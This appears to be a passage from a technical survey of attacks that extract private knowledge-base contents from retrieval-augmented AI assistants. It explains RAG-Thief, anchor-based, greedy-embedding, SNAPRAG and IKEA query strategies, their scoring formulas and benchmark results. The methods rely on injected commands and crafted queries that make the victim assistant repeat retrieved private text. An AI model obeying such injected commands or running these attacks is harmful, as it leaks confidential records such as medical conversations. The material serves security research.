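*RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the answers to earlier queries to write the next ones. The attacker keeps one list of all the chunks extracted so far and another of the chunks still to follow up. In each round, a language model takes a chunk from the follow-up list and writes several passages that might come before it and several that might come after. The attacker uses these passages as queries and adds any new chunks from the answers to both lists.

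The invented passages do not have to be correct. A made-up next page of a story will probably mention the same people and places as the real one, so the two have similar embeddings and the retriever is likely to return the real page. Many operators also overlap neighbouring chunks by a few sentences to preserve context, which makes a chunk's neighbours even easier to find.

The attacker's model was Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues divided each of three small knowledge bases into 100 chunks and allowed 200 queries, each of which retrieved three chunks. For comparison, they had a GPT model write general questions without feedback from the answers. In another version, they told it the subject of the knowledge base. The table shows the percentage of chunks recovered, as a range over three victim language models.

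| Knowledge base | General questions | Questions on the store's subject | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 17–19 | 19–23 | 51–54 |
| Enron emails | 16–18 | 16–17 | 52–58 |
| Five chapters of Harry Potter | 8–9 | 30–35 | 69–73 |

RAG-Thief had no information about the subject in these runs, yet it recovered at least about twice as much as the questions written with knowledge of the subject. However, the conditions were very favourable, because 200 queries returning three chunks each make 600 retrievals, or six for every chunk in the store. Random retrieval would have reached more than 99% of the chunks, while RAG-Thief failed to recover almost half of the medical conversations. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 70%, which only the novel reached in these tests.

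Continuation suits a novel better than a set of medical conversations, because each page of a novel follows from the last, while the conversations are separate records. A conversation about a child's cough doesn't help predict what the next patient will ask. The attacker's model may also have seen Harry Potter in training, which would make its continuations more accurate. Memorization of the book by the victim model is a less likely explanation for the high figure, because the recovered passages broke off at the same arbitrary points as the stored chunks.

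The researchers later renamed the attack CopyBreakRAG and added exploratory queries on subjects outside the text already stolen. They tested it on applications they had built on OpenAI's GPTs and on Coze, a similar platform from ByteDance. In 200 attempts on each application, they recovered between 71% and 89% of the chunks. Attacker models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones recovered only slightly more. The model only has to produce text on roughly the right subject, which a very small one can do.

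### Anchors and relevance scores

An attacker who only continues stolen text tends to stay in the same part of the knowledge base. In *Pirates of the RAG*, Di Maio and colleagues instead had the attacker keep a list of anchors, which are topic words or names that a small open model picks out of the stolen chunks. Each anchor has a relevance score, which falls when the anchor turns up in chunks the attacker already has. The attack starts from a single common word.

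In each round, the attacker draws one or more anchors at random, favouring those with high scores. If anchor $i$ has relevance $r_i$, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_z e^{r_z}}$$

This function, known as the softmax, turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Anchors with low scores can still be chosen, so the attack does not narrow to a few subjects too early. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the preference for high scores is mild, since an anchor with a score of 0 is still chosen 37% as often as one with a score of 1.

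The open model then writes a short text that fits the drawn anchors, and the attacker adds an injected command and sends the query. If the answer contains no chunks, the attacker tries the same text with another command from a small set. The attacker uses a text encoder to compare each returned chunk with those already stolen, and counts it as a duplicate if it is very similar to one of them. The open model extracts anchors from the remaining chunks, and the attacker discards any that nearly match an existing anchor.

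At the end of the round, the scores change as follows:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \max_z r_z & \text{if anchor } i \text{ is new} \\ \max(0,\; r_i - \gamma_i) & \text{if anchor } i \text{ occurs in a duplicate} \\ r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A new anchor therefore starts with the highest current score among existing anchors. Early in the attack, this score is high. Later, when most queries return duplicates and all the scores have fallen, a new anchor starts low and the attack can wind down.

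The penalty $\gamma_i$ depends on how similar the anchor is to the duplicates. If the round produced $m$ duplicates with embeddings $s_1,\dots,s_m$, and $a_i$ is the embedding of anchor $i$, then

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{\cos(s_j, a_i)}}{\sum_z e^{\cos(s_j, a_z)}}$$

For each duplicate, the fraction divides one point among all the anchors and gives the most similar ones the largest shares. An anchor's penalty is its average share across the duplicates. Only anchors that the open model finds in a duplicate lose points. The attack stops when every score reaches 0.

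### Two rounds by hand

The shop's handbook with its four chunks makes a small enough example. Suppose the attacker has already taken chunk A, about managers approving large refunds, and chunk B, about refunds for goods that the warehouse has checked. The open model has picked out the anchors "refund", "manager" and "warehouse", and each has a score of 1. The attacker's encoder, which is not the shop's, gives these cosine similarities:

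| | refund | manager | warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chunk B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In round 1, all three anchors have the same probability, one third. Say the attacker draws "refund" and the query retrieves chunks A and B, both duplicates. For chunk A, the exponentials of the cosines for "refund", "manager" and "warehouse" are 2.23, 2.01 and 1.11. They add up to 5.34 before rounding, so the shares are 0.416, 0.377 and 0.207. For chunk B, the shares are 0.398, 0.242 and 0.360. Averaging the shares across the two chunks gives penalties of 0.407 for "refund", 0.309 for "manager" and 0.284 for "warehouse". Each anchor occurs in at least one of the chunks, so the attacker subtracts each anchor's penalty from its score.

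In round 2, the probabilities are 31% for "refund", 34% for "manager" and 35% for "warehouse". Suppose the attacker draws "warehouse" and retrieves chunk B again, along with chunk C, which is about night deliveries at the rear gate. Chunk B is the only duplicate, so the penalties equal its shares. "Refund" loses 0.398 and "warehouse" loses 0.360, while "manager" keeps its score because it does not occur in chunk B. Chunk C is new, and the open model extracts "gate" from it. "Gate" receives 0.716, which was the highest score at the start of the round.

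| Anchor | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1 | 0.593 | 0.195 |
| manager | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| warehouse | 1 | 0.716 | 0.356 |
| gate | – | – | 0.716 |

The attacker now has a 31% chance of drawing "gate" and an 18% chance of drawing "refund". A query about the gate is likely to retrieve chunk D, the only chunk still missing, which covers when the gate code changes.

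Each anchor loses less as the list grows, because the shares for a duplicate always add up to 1 across all the anchors. With 500 anchors, a typical penalty would be about 0.002, and an anchor with a score of 1 would have to appear in duplicates in hundreds of rounds before it reached 0. Since no penalty is larger than 1, the starting score is a lower bound on how often an anchor may lead to duplicates, though Di Maio and colleagues describe it as an upper bound.

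### Results on three test systems

Di Maio and colleagues built three victim systems, each with a store of 1,000 chunks from public datasets that stood in for private documents. A medical assistant used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and conversations between patients and doctors. A school assistant for children used Phi-3.5 mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and Wikipedia text. A research assistant for chemistry and medicine used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and biomedical text. The medical and school assistants retrieved five chunks per query, and the research assistant retrieved three. The researchers chose the chunks to preserve each dataset's range of subjects, because a sample concentrated on a few topics might make the attack look easier than it is.

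The attacker used Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and the open text encoder Snowflake Arctic. The researchers ran several other attacks on the same victims and stopped each one after 300 rounds. These are the extraction rates, in per cent:

| Source of the queries | Medical assistant | School assistant | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web text | 37.8 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| WikiQA questions | 27.5 | 20.6 | 12.3 |
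| General questions by GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| RAG-Thief | 42.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Anchors with Llama 3.2 1B | 56.2 | 20.1 | 27.4 |

The anchor attack did best on two of the three systems. On the school assistant, the WikiQA questions did slightly better, probably because they happened to suit the Wikipedia text in its knowledge base.

The anchor attack retrieved more of the school assistant's store than the WikiQA questions did, with coverage of 34.5% against 22.1%. It lost its lead because the assistant often failed to repeat the chunks it had retrieved. The December 2024 preprint by Di Maio and colleagues shows that 137 of the 300 rounds against this assistant produced no chunks, whichever injected command the attacker tried, while every round against the medical assistant produced some. Retrying with different commands also added messages, so the 300 rounds took 303 messages to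 the medical assistant, 492 to the research assistant and 716 to the school assistant.

Random retrieval provides a baseline for coverage. Drawing five chunks at random from a store of 1,000, and repeating this 300 times, would retrieve about $1 - 0.995^{300}$ of them, or 78%. The anchor attack covered 56.3% of the medical store and 34.5% of the school store. With three chunks per draw, the random baseline is 59%, and the attack covered 32.9% of the research store. An outsider can't draw chunks at random, because the retriever returns only those that resemble the query, but the comparison shows that even the best of these attacks kept returning to the same parts of the store.

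Given enough time, the attack reached nearly everything. The researchers also let it run until every anchor's score was 0:

| | Medical assistant | School assistant | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (%) | 95.9 | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| Extraction rate (%) | 95.8 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| Rounds | 4,305 | 9,805 | 8,155 |

The last chunks took by far the most rounds to extract. On the medical assistant, the attack had extracted 56.2% of the store after 300 rounds and 86.8% after 1,420, but it took almost 2,900 more to gain the final nine percentage points. Random draws would have reached the same coverage after about 640 rounds. The attack collected more anchors on the school and research assistants than on the medical one, and both runs took about twice as long. This fits the way the penalties shrink as the list of anchors grows. If retries on the school assistant continued at the rate of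 the first 300 rounds, the full run took about 23,000 messages.

The attacker cannot tell in advance how long a run will be. Coşğun and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of attacks that rely on a language model. Another is that each query requires two calls to the attacker's own model, one to write the query and one to pick out anchors. The attacker can fix the number of rounds, as the 300-round test shows, but then gives up the stopping rule and takes whatever the attack has found by the last round.

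RAG-Thief stopped much sooner because it ran out of chunks to extend. Against the medical assistant, it ended after 1,465 rounds, having extracted 68.6% of the store, while the anchor attack had extracted 87.5% by the same point. Against the other two systems, it ended after about 300 rounds, having extracted 8.4% and 15.7%. Di Maio and colleagues tested the original RAG-Thief, which lacked the exploratory queries its developers added later. Those queries might have kept it running longer.

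The version of *Pirates of the RAG* published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025 has the same coverage and extraction figures as the preprint.

### How far the results carry over

The preprint lists several limitations. A chunk counts as extracted at a ROUGE-L score of only 0.5, so the missing half may contain its only private detail. The researchers also did not separate private information from public facts, which makes it hard to judge the harm from a rate of 95.8%. The attack cannot target a particular kind of record, and an attacker would have to set several parameters without knowing the store. The victims were plain RAG systems with nothing to reject queries that contain injected commands.

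Di Maio and colleagues expect the attack to fail if the attacker's model is too simple, because poor anchors would make the relevance scores meaningless. They tested only one attacker model and left the effect of model size to future work. Jiang and colleagues found only small differences between models with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, which suggests that the minimum size is low, although writing a continuation is a different task from picking out anchors.

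All three victims used small open models. Evidence from 2024 suggests that these are harder targets than more capable models. In Qi and colleagues' tests with WikiQA questions, the best scores for faithful copying rose with the size of the victim's model. When Di Maio and colleagues replaced the school assistant's Phi-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini, RAG-Thief's extraction rate after 300 rounds rose from 2.4% to 10.6%. A more capable model follows instructions better, including an attacker's. In a separate 2026 benchmark of extraction attacks, Qi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeated more of their retrieved text than open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

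Commercial products can have protections that a bare model lacks. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPTs in 2024, the simple command that had worked on open models was either refused or returned nothing, so the researchers had to design another. None of these experiments used a victim model from 2025 or 2026, so they do not establish how well current products would resist.

### What feedback contributes

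Questions from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 extracted about three times as much from each of the three systems as questions from GPT-4o-mini, a far stronger model. Di Maio and colleagues credit their adaptive method, which uses earlier answers to shape the next query. Their comparison does not isolate this effect, because GPT-4o-mini was told to ask about general knowledge, so it lacked the knowledge base's subject as well as the earlier answers.

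The RAG-Thief experiments are a fairer test. Telling the question-writing model the subject of the store raised its extraction rate on the novel from under 10% to over 30%, but made little difference on the medical conversations and none on the emails. RAG-Thief, which learned the subject only from the answers, recovered about twice as much as the informed model on the novel and more than twice as much on the other two stores. Feedback therefore gives an attacker the names, events and wording of individual chunks as well as the general topic, and queries built on these details can reach neighbouring chunks.

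The benchmark by Qi and colleagues partly explains why a language model needs this help. Its retrieval score falls with every repeat, and random sentences from a language model given the same prompt every time scored 11.7%, the lowest of six methods. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, since a model given the same instruction repeatedly writes similar sentences. CopyBreakRAG, which gives the model different stolen chunks to work from, scored 26.5%.

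An attacker can also spread queries out without feedback. Another method in the benchmark ignores the answers and uses no language model to write queries. It picks a random point from the embeddings of ordinary English sentences and searches for words whose embedding lies close to that point. This method scored 56.9%, more than twice CopyBreakRAG's score. A related search that also steers away from the stolen chunks scored 60.9%, so feedback added only four percentage points where the queries were already varied.

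The researchers then changed all six methods so that each new query also had to differ from earlier queries. The random-point method rose to 71.8% and overtook the search that used the answers, which reached 67.2%. CopyBreakRAG gained only about one point. An attack can move away from every stolen chunk and still send nearly the same query twice. Continuing a stolen passage makes this likely because the continuations of one chunk resemble one another. The word searches have a practical weakness because they depend more heavily on the attacker's choice of text encoder than natural-language queries do.

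## What the attacker's text encoder does

The attacker cannot see which chunks the victim's encoder will place near a query, so word searches depend on the attacker's own encoder to predict this. Most of that encoder's other work is keeping track of texts the attacker already holds, which the victim's choice of encoder doesn't affect.

### Keeping track of stolen text

Di Maio and colleagues use only embeddings to recognise reworded copies of stolen chunks. Coşğun and colleagues first discard exact copies, then chunks whose embedding is too close to a stored one, and finally chunks whose ROUGE-L overlap with their nearest stored neighbours is too high.

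A lenient duplicate check leads the attacker to waste queries following up text it already has, while a strict one discards new text. For example, two patient records that differ only in the dose of a drug may have nearly the same embedding, so a strict check could discard one of them even if the dose is the private detail. The exact setting may not matter much, though. When Coşğun and colleagues varied the word-overlap limit on one system, the attack needed between 447 and 453 queries to extract half the store.

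The attacker also uses the encoder to merge anchors such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which would lead to the same medical records. This saves queries and helps the attack finish sooner.

Finally, the attacker can measure how new a planned query is by comparing its embedding with those of earlier queries and stolen chunks. This measure is useful only if queries that score as new under the attacker's encoder also retrieve new chunks. Retrieval uses the victim's encoder, which is hidden, so the attacker's encoder has to substitute for it.

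### Why a different encoder can still guide the search

Different encoders do not share a coordinate system. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) embedded the same texts with several open encoders and compared the vectors directly. The average cosine similarity between GTE, which is built on BERT, and GTR, which is built on another open model, T5, was 0.04, about what two unrelated directions would give. Pairs of encoders both built on BERT scored between 0.38 and 0.68.

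The texts can still form similar patterns in both spaces. Jha and colleagues showed this with vec2vec, which relies on those patterns to learn to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's without having both encoders' vectors for any text. The training rewards translations that look like the target encoder's real output, that return to their starting point when translated back, and that keep the similarities between texts. On text from Wikipedia, the translated GTE vector was closer to the correct GTR vector than to any of 8,191 others in 91% of cases.

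For some pairs of encoders, the match was much worse on hospital records. Translation from GTR to E5, another encoder built on BERT, found the right vector for 84% of the Wikipedia texts but only 1% of the records. The translator was trained on Wikipedia text, so the drop may be due to its training data rather than the encoders. The result is still a reason for caution, because many private knowledge bases hold specialist text.

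An attacker with black-box access cannot use vec2vec, because it needs many vectors from the RAG system's encoder and a customer never sees any. It worked almost as well with 50,000 vectors from one of the encoders as with a million, but nearly failed with 10,000. It could help someone who has already stolen the vector database. For extraction through queries, it matters only as evidence that encoders share some structure.

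Several 2026 papers try to identify that structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected earlier comparisons of vision and language models for similarity that comes only from the models' width and depth. After the correction, the models still agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) likewise favours measures based on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only close neighbours agree. It finds agreement in the overall pattern of which items are related, and much less in the distances. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 vision and language encoders also share the directions from one item to another. Much of this evidence concerns models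 of images and text, which presumably differ more than two text encoders do.

If the pattern holds for text encoders, an attacker can trust similarity rankings more than the scores themselves. If one encoder places chunk A closer to a query than chunk B, the other encoder probably will too, but a cosine similarity of 0.7 in the first may correspond to a very different value in the second.

Two studies measured agreement on retrieval directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) compared 19 encoders, including the BGE, GTE and E5 families that the victims in extraction experiments use. For each pair, it divided the number of chunks in both top-ten lists by the number in at least one. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and the paper warns that even encoders that look alike overall may retrieve rather different chunks. That warning is fair for someone choosing an encoder, but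 a score of 0.5 means that the lists share between six and seven chunks out of ten, which is a lot of agreement for an attacker who only wants to avoid retrieving the same chunks again.

*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) reports similar figures for contrastive encoders, which learn by pulling related texts together and pushing unrelated ones apart. Two such encoders chose the same nearest text 70% to 80% of the time, and their lists of the 50 nearest texts had about 27 to 31 in common. Agreement was much weaker when one encoder was not contrastive. The overlap score fell to about 0.2 when the target was an older non-contrastive model. GTE and E5 are both contrastive, so an attacker could use a similar encoder as a reasonable stand-in for either.

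All these figures describe ordinary text. A search that picks words only to score well on one encoder can exploit quirks that no other encoder shares, and the resulting string may land in a very different part of the victim's embedding space. That may be why word searches transferred poorly between encoders in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues.

### Aiming at a chosen point

The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker knows which encoder the victim uses and can run it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) designed the attack to work without a language model on the attacker's side, and describe it in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*.

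In each round, the attacker averages the embeddings of all the chunks taken so far, then adjusts a random vector until its cosine similarity to that average is low. The attacker then searches for a text whose embedding is close to this target vector. The search starts from a meaningless string, tries random replacements for one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and keeps any that bring the embedding closer to the target. The injected command stays in front of the string throughout, so the search chooses the string's tokens to offset the command's effect on the embedding.

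Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 conversations between patients and doctors, using 800 queries that each retrieved 20 chunks. The attack extracted 80.6% of the conversations. Queries made of random tokens extracted less than 20%, as did the same word search when it targeted random points typical of English text. Feedback mattered far more here than in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, where it added four percentage points.

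The range of 80% to 99.8% in the paper's abstract applies only to a system that retrieves 20 chunks at a time. With five, the attack extracted 43.4%. Drawing five chunks at random 800 times would reach 98% of the store, so the attack often retrieved chunks it already had, even with full knowledge of the encoder. One likely reason is that the average hardly moves once the attacker has taken many chunks, so later targets can resemble earlier ones. The target may also lie in a part of the space where the store has no text, in which case the retriever returns the nearest chunks, however distant they are.

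Di Maio and colleagues attacked their three assistants for 300 rounds, first with knowledge of the victim's encoder and then without it. Coverage fell on all three, but the runs also differed in the injected command and in the victim's language model, which was GPT-4o-mini in the first run and one of the small open models in the second. Both differences can affect coverage, because the attacker can steer away only from chunks that the language model repeats, and the command is part of the text that the victim embeds.

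RAG-Thief provides a useful comparison. Di Maio and colleagues made the same kind of changes to its victim model and command, but RAG-Thief never relies on knowing the encoder. These are the coverage figures, in per cent:

| Attack and conditions | Medical assistant | School assistant | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy embedding attack, encoder known, GPT-4o-mini | 38.0 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
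| Greedy embedding attack, encoder unknown, small open model | 27.5 | 4.9 | 15.9 |
| RAG-Thief, GPT-4o-mini | 42.0 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| RAG-Thief, small open model | 42.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

On the medical assistant, the changes barely affected RAG-Thief's coverage, so the greedy attack's loss of 10.5 points there is probably due to the encoder. On the other two assistants, RAG-Thief lost almost three quarters of its coverage, although it never had any knowledge of the encoder. The greedy attack lost about 70% of its coverage on the school assistant and 44% on the research assistant, so the weaker language models and the new command could account for all of that loss. Only the result on the medical assistant is good evidence that the greedy attack needs the right encoder.

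The word search is also slow. In these tests, it took 6 to 19 minutes to prepare a single query, whereas the anchor attack took 11 to 15 seconds.

### Moving away from what is known

SNAPRAG, which Coşğun and colleagues described in November 2026, also works without a language model but does not assume the attacker knows the victim's encoder. It starts from a stolen chunk and changes the wording until the embedding is far enough from the original, without aiming for a target point.

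To decide which changes to make, SNAPRAG uses a novelty objective. Let $T$ be the candidate text, $E(T)$ its embedding in the attacker's encoder, and $S$ the set of embeddings already seen. The objective is minus the mean cosine similarity between the candidate and that set:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{e \in S}\cos(E(T), e)$$

A higher value means the text is less similar to those already in the set. Suppose a stolen chunk has the embedding (1, 0), and the attacker has already generated one query from it, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The next candidate has the embedding (0.6, −0.8). All three vectors have length 1. The candidate's cosine with the chunk is 0.6, and its cosine with the earlier query is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8), or −0.28. The mean is 0.16, so the objective is −0.16. If the candidate had repeated the earlier query, the cosines would be 0.6 and 1, and the objective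 would be −0.8. Both candidates are equally similar to the chunk, but the first scores higher under SNAPRAG's objective because the set also includes the earlier query.

An encoder has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and trying each one at every position in a chunk would take far too long. SNAPRAG uses gradients to narrow the choice, an idea from a 2018 method called HotFlip. The encoder begins by turning each token into an input vector. Working backwards through the encoder, the attacker calculates the gradient $g_\ell$, which gives the direction in which the input vector at position $\ell$ should move to raise the objective fastest. Each possible replacement $v$, with input vector $w_v$, then gets the score

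$$s(\ell, v) = g_\ell \cdot w_v$$

A high score means the replacement points in a helpful direction. One backward pass therefore ranks every replacement at every position, without running the encoder on each altered text.

The score is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and replacing a token is a large one. SNAPRAG allows for this by developing several versions of the text in parallel and periodically embedding the best one in full to measure how far its vector has moved. The search ends when the text is new enough, when it stops getting newer, or when it runs out of steps. Because the search needs gradients, it can't use an encoder that the attacker can reach only through an API, which returns only the finished vector. The trial-and-error search by Cohen and colleagues needs only the vectors.

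For each stolen chunk, SNAPRAG first makes a trial run to find how far from the chunk the search can get. It then generates several queries at evenly spaced distances, beginning with the one closest to the chunk, and adds each finished query to the set of seen embeddings. Later queries have to move away from the earlier ones as well as from the chunk, so they spread out in different directions. Across all chunks, the attacker sends the most distant queries first.

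The set $S$ contains only the chunk and the queries made from it, so the objective does not stop a query from moving away from one stolen chunk and landing near another. An average can also hide one close match among many distant ones. A separate check covers part of this gap by discarding any query too similar to one the attacker has already sent, but it does not compare the query with the other stolen chunks. Coşğun and colleagues say their method forces queries into unexplored regions of the target's store, but the objective cannot guarantee this.

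SNAPRAG adds the injected command only after the search finishes, so the command does not make the candidates more alike during the search. The victim's encoder still embeds the command with the rest of the text, and unlike the attack by Cohen and colleagues, SNAPRAG does nothing to offset the command's effect on the embedding.

### Results on five victims

Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG on five systems with 1,000 chunks each. Two are recreations of the research and school assistants of Di Maio and colleagues. The third holds passages on mixed subjects, the fourth holds papers on COVID-19, and the fifth holds scientific documents. The victim systems used GTE, E5 or BGE as their encoder, and the attacker used Snowflake Arctic. The table compares SNAPRAG's extraction rates, in per cent, with those of RAG-Thief and the anchor attack.

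| Knowledge base | Chunks per query | Query limit | RAG-Thief | Anchor attack | SNAPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical text (research assistant) | 3 | 2,000 | 16.5 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
| Wikipedia text (school assistant) | 5 | 2,000 | 56.2 | 53.2 | 68.5 |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 2,000 | 48.7 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| COVID-19 papers | 10 | 1,000 | 84.0 | 51.9 | 92.1 |
| Scientific documents | 10 | 1,000 | 77.0 | 41.7 | 96.9 |

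SNAPRAG came first on every system, beating the better of the other two by 7.7 to 19.9 percentage points. RAG-Thief's low figure on the biomedical text comes from a run that ended by itself after 350 queries.

SNAPRAG extracted more from the last two systems with half as many queries, but each query returned twice as many chunks. The full query limit allows 10,000 retrievals on every system except the research assistant, which allows 6,000. The number of retrievals therefore cannot explain why SNAPRAG extracted more than 90% of the scientific texts but less than 70% of the Wikipedia passages. The last two systems had both a larger language model, with 8 billion parameters, and different text, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the model and the text.

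SNAPRAG needed between 208 and 997 queries to extract half of each store. According to the paper's abstract, this is up to 6.77 times fewer than existing attacks need. That figure compares SNAPRAG with the anchor attack on the scientific documents, where RAG-Thief did much better than the anchor attack. Compared with the stronger rival on each system, SNAPRAG needed 1.2 to 2 times fewer queries. Random draws would have reached half of each store after about 70 to 230 queries, depending on the number of chunks per query, so SNAPRAG took three to seven times as many.

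Most of the remaining waste comes from retrieval. On the mixed-subject store, Coşğun and colleagues also gave SNAPRAG a perfect copy of every retrieved chunk, as if the language model never failed to repeat one. The number of queries needed to extract half the store fell only from 453 to 412.

SNAPRAG's lead seems to be more than luck, because it was again ahead on all five systems in a second set of query counts, which the paper gives alongside its cost figures. SNAPRAG's own counts differed by less than 10% between the two sets. Small gaps are weaker evidence, because changing one SNAPRAG setting at a time moved its extraction rate on the mixed-subject store between 64.1% and 70.8% after 1,000 queries, mostly without a clear trend. RAG-Thief's results varied even more. It reached 56.2% on the school assistant in this paper but only 8.4% in the tests by Di Maio and colleagues.

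The results show that an open encoder can guide a successful word search against an encoder from another family. Coşğun and colleagues did not run SNAPRAG with the victim's own encoder, so it is unclear how much the mismatch weakens the attack. SNAPRAG may depend less on a close match between encoders than an attack that targets a specific embedding, because it only needs to move away from a text, and many embeddings meet that goal.

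### The same command for every attack

SNAPRAG also has its own injected command and its own rules for picking chunks out of the answers, so its lead could come from these and not from its queries. To find out, Coşğun and colleagues gave both to the other attacks and repeated the test on three of the systems, with 2,000 queries each. These are the extraction rates, in per cent:

| Attack | Command | Research assistant | School assistant | Mixed subjects |
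|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | Its own | 16.5 | 56.2 | 48.7 |
| RAG-Thief | SNAPRAG's | 44.6 | 17.4 | 49.2 |
| Anchor attack | Its own | 61.0 | 53.2 | 71.6 |
| Anchor attack | SNAPRAG's | 57.4 | 68.1 | 26.9 |
| SNAPRAG | Its own | 69.7 | 68.5 | 79.3 |

On the school assistant, the anchor attack's deficit to SNAPRAG shrank from 15.3 points to 0.4, and it reached half the store after 855 queries, compared with 942 for SNAPRAG. SNAPRAG's advantage there came from the command and the way it reads the answers. SNAPRAG stayed clearly ahead on the other two systems, but partly because the anchor attack did worse with the new command than with its own.

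The drop on the mixed-subject store, from 71.6% to 26.9%, is hard to explain. Coşğun and colleagues write that their mechanism slightly degrades performance in some cases, but this loss is 45 points. They stopped the anchor attack there after 10,000 queries, when it had still not extracted half the store. The command may have shifted the anchor queries towards chunks the attack already had, or the new rules may have passed on text that produced poor anchors. In either case, the command and the search affect each other, so swapping one does not cleanly measure the other. Testing SNAPRAG with a rival's command would have helped, because every attack in this comparison used a command chosen for SNAPRAG's queries.

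In the main comparison, the researchers also limited the anchor attack to one command, although its designers allowed up to four. This was probably fair, because a message used for a retry succeeded about half as often as one used for a new query. In the original tests on the research assistant, the first command failed in 99 of 300 rounds, and retries succeeded in 64 of those but required 192 extra messages.

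SNAPRAG took the most from the COVID-19 papers and the scientific documents, but Coşğun and colleagues did not repeat the same-command test on those two stores. Its lead there could also be partly due to the command.

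## Extraction through ordinary questions

Most of the attacks on knowledge bases described so far inject a command to get near-exact copies of the chunks. The operator can check whether a query contains such a command and whether an answer repeats the retrieved text. Implicit extraction uses no injected command and relies on answers to ordinary questions.

SNAPRAG's altered texts don't have to make sense, because they only steer the retriever, while the command tells the language model what to write. An implicit query, by contrast, has to be a question that the retrieved chunks can answer, and a fixed template often fails to produce one. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) sent 128 queries to a system running DeepSeek-V3, each built from one template that asked for everything about a topic word. The system answered 53% of them when its store held medical conversations, 20% when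 it held descriptions of Pokémon and 16% when it held material on Harry Potter. When a language model wrote natural questions around the topic words, the system answered 99%, 83% and 94%.

### From one topic word to the next

*Silent Leaks* describes an attack called IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack), which starts from the store's general topic, such as healthcare. A language model lists words related to the topic, and the attacker uses a text encoder to select the first anchors, which are words whose embeddings are close enough to the topic's but not too close to one another. For each query, the attacker draws an anchor, and the language model writes questions about it until at least one has an embedding close to the anchor's.

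Past answers show the attacker which anchors to avoid. A query has failed if the system refuses to answer, or if the answer has little to do with the question. Anchors close to a failed query collect penalties, and the probability of drawing anchor $w$ is

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\beta \Psi(w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta \Psi(w')}}$$

where $\Psi(w)$ is the sum of the anchor's penalties, all of them negative, and $\beta$ sets how much they matter. If each failure costs one point and $\beta$ is 1, an anchor close to two failed queries is 14% as likely to come up as an anchor close to none. Di Maio and colleagues use the same function for their relevance scores, but their anchors lose points for leading to duplicates. IKEA's lose points for leading outside the store's subject.

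After a useful answer, the attacker moves to a nearby concept instead of drawing again. The language model proposes new anchors based on the question and the answer. If $q$ and $y$ are the embeddings of the question and the answer, the next anchor is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \cos(w, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(w, y) \ge \gamma \cos(q, y)$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The new anchor has to stay reasonably close to the answer, and among those that do, the attacker takes the one least like the question.

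Suppose a question about refunds and its answer have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.75. A new anchor then needs a similarity of at least $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ to the answer. "Manager" scores 0.7 with the answer and 0.6 with the question, "warehouse" scores 0.65 and 0.3, and "pension" scores 0.2 and 0.1. "Pension" falls below the threshold. Of the other two, "warehouse" is less similar to the question, so it becomes the next anchor. The attacker repeats this process until the system refuses or until a question or answer closely resembles an earlier one, and then draws a fresh anchor.

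The condition also adjusts how far away the next anchor can be. If the question and answer match closely, there are probably many documents around them, so the next anchor has to stay near. A loose match suggests the edge of a cluster, so the next anchor can be farther away. On three stores, Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 between this similarity and the number of documents close to the question. The similarity is therefore a usable signal, but it leaves more than half of the variation in that number unexplained.

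### What IKEA's scores measure

Wang and colleagues sent 256 queries to systems running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They scored each attack by its extraction efficiency, the share of all retrievals that returned a new chunk, with refused queries counted as wasted. GPT-4o wrote IKEA's questions, though a small open model did nearly as well. These are the scores, in per cent, with no defence in place:

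| Knowledge base | Entries | RAG-Thief | Greedy embedding attack | Anchor attack | IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 112,000 | 29 | 41 | 19 | 87 |
| Harry Potter | 26,000 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 67 |
| Pokémon | 1,270 | 17 | 29 | 12 | 61 |
| Passages on many subjects | 5.33 million | 8 | 10 | 13 | 65 |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 58 |

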